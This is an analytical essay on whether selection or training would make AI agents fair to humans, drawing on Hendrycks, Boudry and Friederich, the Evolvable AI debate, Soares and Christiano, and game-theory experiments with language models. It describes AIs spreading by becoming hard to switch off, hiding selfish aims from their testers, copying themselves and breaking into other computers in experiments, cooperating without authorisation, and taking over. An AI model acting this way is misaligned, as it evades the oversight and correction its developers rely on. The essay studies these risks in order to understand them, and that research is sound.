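The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in 2008 about three people who find a pie in a forest. Yancy wants equal thirds. Zaire wants half because he is hungry, with a quarter for each of the others. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie, but proposes to settle the dispute by giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Averaging the three opinions gives Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each.

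Yancy objects that this rewards selfishness, and he is right, since Zaire raises his share from 33 to 39 percent by asking for half and could have raised it to 56 percent by asking for everything. Xannon's method also never reaches a rule that is beyond dispute, because Zaire can reject the rule that each opinion counts equally, and then any rule for settling that dispute. Yancy concludes that fairness must be something other than agreement, because giving men twice as much pie as women would be unfair even if everyone in a society believed it was right.

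In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky regards fairness as a logical standard, comparable to arithmetic. Two times three is six, even though nobody can find the number six among the atoms of two heaps of three apples. Similarly, applying the standard of fairness to three people and an unclaimed pie gives each person a third. In his view, rejecting this answer doesn't change it, just as disliking multiplication doesn't change the product.

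This gives him a way to sort disagreements about what is fair. Some people misapply a standard they share. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of three starving people alive, someone may insist on equal slices even though their own idea of equity, properly worked out, calls for a lottery. Others have a fact wrong, such as the number of pies. And some mean a different standard by the word "fair", so they aren't disagreeing about the same subject.

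The last kind of case is also a weakness in the theory. Equal and proportional fairness give the same division of the pie only because nobody has earned it. When one person has picked the berries and another has built the oven, the two standards give different divisions. Even if each standard is as fixed as arithmetic, that doesn't determine which one "fair" refers to, so people still have to choose between them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that fairness becomes more complicated in such cases.

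His standard also doesn't motivate minds that don't care about it. In another essay from 2008 he imagined creatures whose deepest concern is to sort pebbles into heaps of prime numbers. They would split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and they would find music pointless because it sorts no pebbles. They could agree with humans on every fact, including what is right by human standards and what is correct by theirs, and still go on sorting. He later gave the example of an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He says it cares no more than a pocket calculator does about whether life is better than paperclips.

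A series of essays on the forum LessWrong is more optimistic. It builds on the theory of morality as cooperation, which Curry and his colleagues tested in 60 societies, and treats moral rules as ways to help groups cooperate. The series claims that any intelligent agent could derive many moral truths from first principles, and so might arrive at values compatible with ours without anyone instilling them. The argument relies partly on Immanuel Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same rule.

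That test rules out some unfair conduct. If everyone demands six of the ten fish, all the demands fail and everyone goes hungry. But the test doesn't single out equal division, because everyone could follow the rule that northerners take six and southerners four without wasting any fish. Harsanyi's procedure, in which people choose before they know their side, doesn't rule out this rule either if they care only about their average catch. To rule it out, a person must accept the moral premise that being born on the north shore is no reason for a larger share. A northerner can reject that premise without making a mistake in logic.

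The theory of morality as cooperation has a similar limit, since it also counts deference to superiors as moral, and deference can hold an unfair group together. Knowing how groups stay together gives an agent a practical reason to cooperate as long as it needs the others. That reason would not apply to the creatures Hume imagined, who were so weak that no one would need their goodwill.

Yudkowsky and the LessWrong series could agree that a very intelligent mind would be able to work out what fairness requires, but they disagree about whether that would make it behave better. Knowing a standard is different from being motivated to follow it, though the two often go together in people, who mostly learn rules of fairness among others who enforce them. A con man may understand exactly what his victims consider fair, because he needs that knowledge to deceive them.

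Philosophers disagree about whether a standard can give someone a reason to act even if following it serves nothing he wants. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot compared morality with etiquette. A rude man breaks the rules of etiquette whether or not he cares about them, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to care. If fairness is like etiquette in this way, an agent can be unfair without being irrational. Anyone who claims that fairness gives people reasons to act regardless of what they want has to show how it differs from etiquette.

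Thomas Nagel tried to do this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), starting from the question of how you would like it if someone did that to you. If a man resents being hurt, he usually thinks that other people had a reason not to hurt him. But then he has the same kind of reason not to hurt them, unless he can explain why his own pain is special. This argument applies to Zaire's claim that he should get half the pie because he is hungry. If hunger justifies a larger share, it does so for anyone equally hungry, which may well include Yancy.

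Later in the dialogue, Zaire stops claiming that his hunger justifies anything. He wants half the pie, Yancy wants him to have a third, and he sees nothing more to discuss. Nagel would answer that a person who sees himself as only one person among others cannot think this way about his own needs. That may be true of most humans. But a mind that had never regarded its wants as justified, and never resented anyone for thwarting them, could think this way without being inconsistent. Yancy might still be right to call its demand unfair, but telling it so would not get him his third of the pie.

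## Whether selection would make artificial agents fair to humans

Reasoning alone may not make an artificial agent treat people fairly, and selection might not either. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) examines the mechanisms that favoured cooperation among our ancestors and concludes that most of them would lead AIs to cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

### What selection requires

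The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, they must resemble the ones they derive from, and some variants must leave more copies than others. Software can meet these conditions as well as animals or customs can.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs and place different limits on them. A careless company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Developers build new systems from the code, data and designs of old ones. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and rival companies imitate the successful ones.

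AI systems can spread for reasons other than usefulness. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI so entangled in daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off. Suppose 1 percent of the AI assistants in some industry are like this. In each round of replacement, firms drop 10 percent of the ordinary assistants but only 5 percent of the entangled ones, and fill the gaps with copies of the assistants that remain. After 85 rounds, half of all assistants are hard to switch off, although no firm wanted that and no assistant planned it. This takes about seven years if each round lasts a month, but less than three months if each lasts a day. Hendrycks expects AI evolution to be fast because its speed depends on how quickly generations pass.

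Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, using the word unusually broadly for any behaviour that spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job is selfish in this sense, even if it got the work by doing it better. So is an AI that is generous to similar AIs and indifferent to people. Selfish agents could therefore divide everything equally among themselves, including what they took from others. Hendrycks's argument bears on fairness to humans only if the agents also gain by giving humans a worse deal.

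### Mechanisms that work for humans

Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms that produce cooperation among humans and asks whether each would extend from AIs to people.

| Mechanism | Condition | Human case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side can benefit the other, or a good name brings rewards | Crewmates return favours | Lasts only while humans have something to offer |
| Kin selection | Relatedness is greater than cost divided by benefit | Parents and siblings help each other | Favours similar AIs over humans |
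| Selection between groups | Groups whose members help each other outdo other groups | Loyal tribes defeat divided ones | Favours groups of AIs without humans |
| Moral reasoning | Moral truths exist, are good for humans and move those who know them | Some people extend their concern to strangers | Fails if any part of the condition fails |
| Incentives | Rewards go to good conduct and not to its appearance | Praise, wages and punishment | Developers can reward good conduct in training |
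| Conscience | Restraint holds when nobody is watching | People return lost money | A built-in check could block harmful actions |
| Reverse dominance hierarchy | No individual is stronger than all the others together | Foragers restrain would-be chiefs | AIs and humans could jointly restrain a dangerous AI |

Reciprocity would weaken gradually as human help became less useful to an agent. Suppose, as before, that an agent gives up 1 by helping and gains 3 when the help is returned, so that returning favours is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is above one third. If the agent improves until human help is worth only 1.25, the chance must be above four fifths. Once human help is worth less than 1, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks draws a comparison with ravens, with which people rarely cooperate because they gain little from it. But besides offering their skills, humans control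 electricity, computers and permission to operate, so reciprocity could last for as long as AIs cannot get these in other ways.

Hendrycks reverses the condition for kin selection. He writes that it happens only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness, but Hamilton's rule requires relatedness to be greater than that ratio. His version would make sacrifice easiest between strangers. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the relatedness between an AI and a human is about zero, so under the correct rule selection would not favour any sacrifice by the AI. Two copies of one model, however, resemble clones. Selection could favour a copy that gives up less than the other gains, provided that the help leads to more copies of the model. Helping another copy finish a report, for example, has no evolutionary benefit if nobody copies either of them as a result.

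Hendrycks expects competition between groups to make matters worse. Chimpanzees often help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy, and AIs might likewise cooperate among themselves and compete with people. This resembles the warlike outcome in Choi and Bowles's simulation, where generosity within groups spread together with hostility to outsiders. But competing groups can also include both humans and AIs, as when companies that employ both compete with each other. If the most successful of these companies are those where people and AIs work well together, competition favours AIs that work well with people. Hendrycks answers that a company without people would beat them all once people no longer added anything.

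He also doubts that clever AIs would reason their way to decency. Even an AI that found the true morality and acted on it might not be good for humans. If the truth were that agents should maximise pleasure, a powerful AI could conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that digital minds would get more pleasure from the same resources. An AI that chose rules for society without knowing its own place in it might not consider that it could be a human, just as people who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they could be cows.

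Hendrycks is more optimistic about the mechanisms in the last three rows of the table. Incentives and a built-in conscience don't depend on humans being useful to AIs or related to them, but they do require humans to control how AIs learn and what they can do, and to recognise bad conduct. Hendrycks illustrates the difficulty with a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. The dog went on to rescue more children, and people eventually discovered that it was pushing them in. Punishment has a similar weakness. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because aggressive people often behave well when they might be caught.

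A reverse dominance hierarchy depends more on the AIs themselves. Hendrycks imagines a coalition of AIs and humans that would stop any single AI from seizing control. The coalition would fail against an AI stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if its AIs turned on the humans. He thinks the AIs would have to depend on people in some way, and compares this to the partnership between corals and algae. Such a partnership can last, but it is very unequal, since the corals receive as much as 90 percent of the organic material the algae produce in return for shelter.

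### Whether AI systems already favour each other

If kinship or group loyalty will make AIs side with one another, present systems might already show signs of it. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for such signs with a method adapted from studies of job discrimination. They had language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option that a language model had described. A small group of human readers generally showed a weaker preference for the AI-written descriptions.

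This is good evidence that models are biased towards AI-written text, but weak evidence that they favour AI authors. A model may prefer such text because it resembles what the model itself would write, or because the model finds it clearer. Researchers could separate these explanations from favouritism by putting false labels on the texts. Models that chose whatever was labelled "written by an AI" would be favouring AI authors, while models that ignored the labels and followed the style would only be preferring a style.

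The person who loses out may not care whether an AI meant to help another AI. Suppose two job applicants are equally good, but one uses an AI to write the application. The AI-written application has a 60 percent chance of passing each of three automated screenings, and the human-written one has a 40 percent chance. The applicant who used AI gets through all three 22 percent of the time, and the other only 6 percent. This violates procedural fairness because the screening treats equally good applicants differently, even though no AI is trying to help another. The beneficiary is also a human, who knew to use an AI or could afford one.

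In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that AI agents had cooperated with one another at scale without authorisation. Cooperation alone doesn't show that agents are loyal to other AIs, since they may cooperate because they have similar tasks and find one another useful. To support Hendrycks's account of kin selection, researchers would also have to show that helping similar systems caused AIs to leave more copies. Training on similar text and tasks could produce a bias towards other AIs, or a habit of cooperating, without any such selection.

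### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Fighting dogs are vicious because their breeders wanted that. In both cases, the result depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for.

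By this test, current AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two ideas of natural selection. They say he uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that selection acts on AIs, but then predicts the selfishness that blind selection produces in nature. Hendrycks anticipates the objection in an appendix, where he argues that companies can't choose as freely as breeders can, because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive. If so, it makes little difference that people do the selecting.

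The example of the entangled assistants supports part of each side's argument. Firms were already choosing which assistants to keep, but the trait of being hard to switch off spread anyway because nobody was looking for it. If testers inspected the assistants in every round and discarded any they found hard to switch off, they would need to catch only slightly more than 5 percent of the entangled ones per round for the trait to decline. People who look ahead can therefore quite easily stop a trait with a modest advantage from spreading. But if some entangled assistants look normal in tests, and testers catch only 2 percent of those, that variety will spread.

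Boudry and Friederich reply to a similar worry about AIs that hide their aims from the people selecting them. They argue that an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them, so its deception can't explain where the aims came from. If the aims evolved gradually, each generation would have had to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and responding. This is a reasonable challenge to stories about scheming machines, but it is less effective against traits that pass tests by accident. For example, farmers who weed rice fields by hand have unintentionally favoured weeds that look like rice, even though weeds have no aims to hide.

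Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as companies and countries competed. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they add that breeders worked successfully for centuries without understanding genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

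The comparison with airlines works best where a bad product harms the customers who buy it. Passengers on an unsafe airline risk their own lives, but a company that buys a ruthless AI agent may put most of the risk on other people, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. When that happens, customers have little reason to select against ruthlessness, and safety depends on laws and liability.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI need not be safe. An army that bred AIs to kill efficiently would control their reproduction completely. Domesticated AI need not be fair either, because domestication makes agents serve whoever controls the copying. Suppose boat owners buy AI agents to bargain with deckhands, and keep copying the agents that bring back the most fish. The owners may end up with perfectly obedient agents that are experts at leaving a deckhand with one fish out of ten.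 If deckhands could buy equally good agents, the shares might be more even, but that would depend on who had access to the technology and on what each side could get without a deal.

### What would happen if they went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Such AIs would be like domesticated animals that go feral when they escape and breed without human control. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. But the AIs would then choose which traits to select for, and nothing guarantees that they would choose fairness to humans.

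In April 2026, virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry made much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They report that in decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, selfish copying in such environments has reliably produced cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. An AI would therefore not need human-level intelligence to become a serious pest.

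Evolvable AI could also evolve faster than an animal. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. The three scientists want humans to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

To see why they insist on complete control, suppose each runaway copy starts three more before it stops running, and defenders delete 80 percent of new copies before they can copy themselves. Each copy leaves 0.6 successors on average, and the outbreak dies out. But if a few copies have a trait that lets half of their successors escape deletion, each leaves 1.5, and their numbers grow. By deleting the others, the defenders have selected the copies that are hardest to delete. Boudry makes the same point about pests and germs in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to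 Go Feral* (May 2026), noting that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

The essay is nonetheless a reply to Müller and his colleagues. Boudry welcomes their distinction, which he thinks matches his own between domestication and blind evolution. He also agrees that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, but disagrees about how close the danger is. He made the same objection in a letter to the journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

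They argue, in part, that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, and tests easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a million uses after release would produce about 100 disasters. This is a good reason to be cautious about breeding, but selection spreads a rare failure only if the failure helps the system leave more copies.

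They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that such abilities would let evolution begin. They argue that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

The breeder scenario still describes present systems better, because people and companies decide which models to train, release and retire. A system copying itself in an experiment does not show that a population has been reproducing for generations. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, similarly classes today's language models as systems that developers repeatedly retrain and update but that do not reproduce independently. But the abilities needed to leave the breeder scenario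 are appearing, so this classification could change without a sudden escape.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to notice such a change. They would check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
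- it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- something favours some variants over others, such as market success or skill at evading removal;
- it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. That provides variation and lasting changes. But one agent revising itself is different from many agents whose lines of descent grow or die out. Ordinary safety tests, which measure how capable or deceptive a model is, could miss the difference. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's descent and forbid it to acquire computing power or deploy itself without supervision.

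### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Hendrycks and his critics treat humans and AIs as separate parties, one of which may breed, exploit or replace the other. But in 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. The precedent is an ancient merger of two microbes, which produced the type of cell that makes up all animals and plants.

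If two partners can reproduce only together, neither is likely to gain much by harming the other. This would remove much of the conflict that worries Hendrycks. But joint reproduction requires much more than people relying on AI every day. Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for combinations of humans and AI. They would need to differ from one another, produce new combinations that resembled them, and do so at different rates.

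Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, described a simple way to meet these conditions. If society gave each child an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, children would inherit the partnership along with their parents' genes. Families whose partnerships worked well might then have more children, and selection would act on human and machine together. The AI would not need to become part of anyone's body or genes, as long as there was a dependable rule for passing it on.

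Rainey's 2026 paper compares this with two other routes. In the first, a lasting AI system that never reproduces could influence which people have children, for example by guiding their decisions, but it would be part of their environment rather than half of a reproducing pair. In the second, AIs would reproduce by themselves, and they and humans could come to depend on each other, as some species do. That route begins with the independent copying that Müller and his colleagues want to prevent, and the partners would need ways to punish or avoid cheats until their interests had merged.

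Inheritance from parents looks safer, but software changes much faster than families do. Suppose the AIs of two families differ, and each yearly update preserves 80 percent of the difference. After 25 years, when the children have children of their own, only 0.4 percent remains. Selection would then have almost no differences to act on. For it to work, each family's AI would have to stay distinct through decades of updates, and developers have little reason to arrange that.

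Businesses may be a more likely place for such units to form. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests AI could change this. If a portable AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, people could copy it to start a similar company and hire new staff to work with it. Markets would then favour the combinations of staff and AI that were best at producing successful copies. Rainey expects such companies to choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

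A merger could therefore end the conflict on poor terms for humans. When the two ancient microbes combined, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Selection acting on the merged entity favours keeping each part working, which may require giving that part much less than a fair share.

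## Whether training can give artificial agents a sense of fairness

Whatever selection favours among AI systems, developers also shape each one by training it. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output scores well by some measure. If the measure rewards fair dealing, or if the program learns by imitating fair people, the program might come to care about how much each party gets without any evolutionary history.

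### Why kindness might not carry over

The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that developers shouldn't count on training to give an AI a sense of fairness. He was answering people who think an AI could well come to care about others if it grows up among them and its trainers reward it for treating them well. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, because other people can often tell who is only pretending to care, and pretenders do worse as a result.

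Soares replied with four claims:

- Other traits can do the work that kindness did. Kind ancestors left more descendants, presumably because kindness won them allies. An agent could also win allies through a record of honesty, by letting others inspect its reasoning, or by merging with them.
- Human kindness depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating people notice and how far they adopt one another's aims. A mind that differed in these details might not be kind in any sense that people would recognize.
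- Empathy may depend on how human brains work. If people use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI that represents people quite differently from itself might predict their pain accurately and not be troubled by it.
- Reflection may undo what training achieved. An AI might be kind to the person in front of it, yet recommend ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. If it notices the conflict, it may keep the game theory and discard the kindness.

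He supports the last claim with a human example. Someone who enjoys sneering at a rival group, but has a slight doubt about it, may think it over and stop, even though the pleasure was stronger than the doubt. In the same way, an AI could have a strong tendency to be kind in everyday use and still give it up when it reconsiders its aims.

A sense of fairness is especially hard to identify from behavior alone. An agent that wants only fish may need a deckhand to help catch them. It may offer him five out of ten because he would refuse less, then keep all ten once it can fish without him. While it still needs him, trainers who look only at its offers can't distinguish it from an agent that cares about equal shares.

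### What his critics reject

Soares was answering, among others, supporters of shard theory, who think rewards build up many small values, or shards, each active in situations like those where it formed. Caring about others would then be a common result of learning around them, so shard theorists reject the claim that kindness needs a rare combination of details. They can grant that honesty or reputation would serve the same purpose as kindness, as long as real caring is common enough for trainers to aim at it. They also argue that if a mind's existing values guide its reflection, a shard of kindness has some influence on whether it survives that reflection.

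The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he disagreed that it would almost certainly kill everyone. His argument relied on kindness, which he defined as spending at least a tiny fraction of one's resources on giving weaker beings what they want. He argued that people collectively would spend more than a millionth of their resources this way, and he saw no good reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind.

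Christiano argues that kindness need not be rare just because human kindness depends on many details. Ten accidents of history and brain structure may each have made humans a little kinder, but other minds will have had their own accidents. If a mind has an independent, even chance of having each of ten features, and kindness requires all ten, only one mind in 1,024 is kind. If each feature adds some kindness by itself, all but one in 1,024 are at least slightly kind. Soares's argument requires something close to the first case, and listing more details doesn't show which case is real.

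Christiano also doesn't think it matters much that other traits could replace kindness, because a tiny amount of kindness is so slight a disadvantage that selection would hardly remove it. He adds that AIs learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and that training rewards them for behaving kindly. He found one opposing argument fairly convincing, which is that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. Long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

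Soares answered that "giving weaker beings what they want" covers too many things. An AI might grant wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's wants, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense, because people who met a young alien species would probably teach it about friendship instead of simply fulfilling its desires. He was not sure that he was more than 90 percent confident in his own view.

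Both men reason from a single intelligent species, so neither can be very sure how common kindness is. But Christiano's minimum would satisfy few people who want fairness, because an agent that controlled ten million fish and gave humans ten of them would meet it.

### Inequity aversion as a reward

Developers can avoid part of this dispute by making equality one of the things they reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually does more of whatever earns rewards. They added the two terms of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to each agent's ordinary reward. These terms penalize an agent for having less than others (α) or more than others (β).

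Five agents collected apples in two simple video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, and it can't pick apples while it does so. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and never grow back in an area that has been picked bare. Agents in both games can fine one another. Ordinary learners did badly in both because they grabbed apples and left too few for later.

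With five agents, the formula averages the gaps between an agent and each of the other four. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α, the weight on being behind, set to 5 and β, the weight on being ahead, set to 0.05. Suppose one agent has ten apples and the others have none. That agent is ahead by ten on average, so it loses 0.05 × 10, or half an apple's worth of reward. Each of the others is behind by 2.5 on average, so it loses 5 × 2.5, or 12.5 apples' worth. Since agents pick apples at different moments, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

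In Cleanup, discomfort at being ahead increased cooperation, but dislike of being behind did not. In Harvest, dislike of being behind helped far more than discomfort at being ahead, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others for picking too much. Both terms work partly by giving the learner an immediate penalty, which it can easily connect with the apple it just picked. It has trouble connecting that apple with an empty orchard much later.

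This is good evidence that developers can build a dislike of inequality into agents, and that it can help a group. It also shows that such an agent may insist on fair treatment for itself while offering other players very little unless they can refuse. An agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 would refuse any share below about 45 percent in an ultimatum game. In a dictator game it would give nothing away, because its discomfort would offset only ten cents of each dollar it kept.

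The agents also compared themselves only with one another and could see everyone's running total. To include humans, developers would have to measure how well each person was doing, and the agent might learn to improve the measurement instead of the person's life. It could also close a gap by making the other party poorer. Researchers are still trying variations on this approach. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), for example, gives players of the ultimatum game two objectives, fairness and their own payoff.

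### Learners who are rewarded only with money

Other researchers have left fairness out of the reward to see whether it appears anyway. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had two programs play the ultimatum game over and over, taking turns as proposer. The possible offers were 30, 50 and 80 percent of the money, and a responder could set any of the same three figures as a minimum. Each program kept a table with the estimated value of every choice, given what had happened in the previous round. After a round it updated the choice it had just made:

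new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (payoff + g × best value available next)

Here *a* is the learning rate and *g* is the weight on future payoffs. A program with a low *a* changes its estimates slowly and so retains more of its past experience. When *a* was low and *g* was high, the programs mostly settled on offering and demanding half. When *a* was high or *g* was low, they usually settled on the low offer.

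A responder who refuses 30 percent loses 30. If the proposer then raises the offer to 50, the responder gains 20 in every later round and recovers the loss after a round and a half as responder. A responder who refuses 10 percent loses only 10 and can gain 40 a round, while one who refuses 45 percent loses 45 and can gain only 5 a round, so recovering the loss takes nine rounds. The results follow this pattern. With *a* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.9, fair choices were almost universal when the low offer was 10 percent, fell to about 80 percent when it was 25 percent, and were about as common as low ones when it was 45 percent.

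Refusing does not always work. Sometimes the proposer holds out longer, the responder goes back to accepting, and the low offer stays.

Zheng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learners who value experience and future rewards need no outside help to become fair. Their setup gave the learners a good deal of help. The same two players met for 100 million rounds before the researchers took their measurements, and they could choose from only three offers, one of which was exactly half. In a later survey, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that other models of learning may reproduce the same behaviour.

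These programs also never develop a preference for equal shares. They offer half because their partner would refuse less, and the same rewards would teach them to give nothing in a dictator game, where the partner can't refuse. This is what Soares meant by another trait taking the place of kindness. Learning from money alone can therefore produce fair offers to partners who can refuse unfair ones, but it doesn't protect people who have no way to refuse.

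### Models that learn from human writing

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train them further to give helpful and acceptable answers. Human writing reflects human evolution and culture, and includes a great deal about sharing. A model can learn from this writing without facing famine, rivals or the need for a mate. It can also write as a kind person would without rediscovering every detail of human kindness or having anything like a human brain. This weakens two of Soares's claims, at least as far as behaviour is concerned.

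*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested Gemma-7B, a small Google model, on ultimatum games with 2 to 10 units to divide, repeating each version 100 times. When the prompt gave the players a gender, average offers were between 46 and 48 percent. As a responder, the model accepted almost any positive offer. From these choices, the paper estimated α, the aversion to being behind, at 0.454 and β, the aversion to being ahead, at 0.542. Typical human figures are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so the model seemed to reverse the usual human pattern.

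The estimate of α doesn't fit the model's behaviour very well. According to the formula, a player with that α refuses any offer below 24 percent, including one unit in ten. The model's generous offers and ready acceptance are clearer evidence than the numbers. They fit a polite assistant better than someone with a human sense of fairness, who also resents being cheated.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internals of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given $100 in a dictator game, the model gave away 46.4 percent on average, compared with about 28 percent for people. A prompt describing it as "a generous decision maker" raised this to 49.1 percent, and replacing "generous" with "selfish" lowered it to 22.1 percent.

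The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. Some promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others "zero" and "minimal".

To test whether the features caused the giving, the researchers recorded the features' values under one prompt and inserted them while the model answered the other. Features that were also active in multi-step reasoning tasks had the largest effect. Inserting their values from the selfish prompt while the model answered the generous one cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. The same change cut giving by 1 point for features linked to quicker associations and by 0.6 points for a random group of the unclassified features.

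Zhang and colleagues also pushed the model's activity in the generous or selfish direction during other games. In the trust game, an investor hands over money that grows, and hopes the other player will return some. The model normally invested 16.4 percent. Pushing it toward generosity raised this to 43.2 percent, and pushing it toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8 percent. Offers and minimum demands in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions, but answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed.

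This is fairly good evidence that one internal source influences the model's answers in several games, so the model probably hasn't just memorized a separate answer for each. But the researchers found that source by comparing a generous character with a selfish one, so it may control which character the model plays, and the model can evidently play either. The experiment also covers only one small model.

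Language models can even reproduce the influence of moods. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in the small model Qwen3-4B, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. With sadness or disgust, it rejected unfair offers more often, and with sadness it gave more in the dictator game, as people do in similar experiments. When the feeling came from the prompt, the model tended to reason that because it was sad, it should choose a certain way. It may have been applying common beliefs about sad people, which is different from having empathy.

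### The same game with bigger numbers

A model with a stable attitude to its own and other players' payoffs should behave the same when the units change. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. If both players cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. They multiplied all four penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

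A purely selfish player should ignore this change, and so should an inequity-averse one, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula the change multiplies the value of every outcome by the same factor. Five commercial models each played against copies of themselves, for a total of 10,000 games. One line of the prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns show the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" players, in percentage points.

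| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

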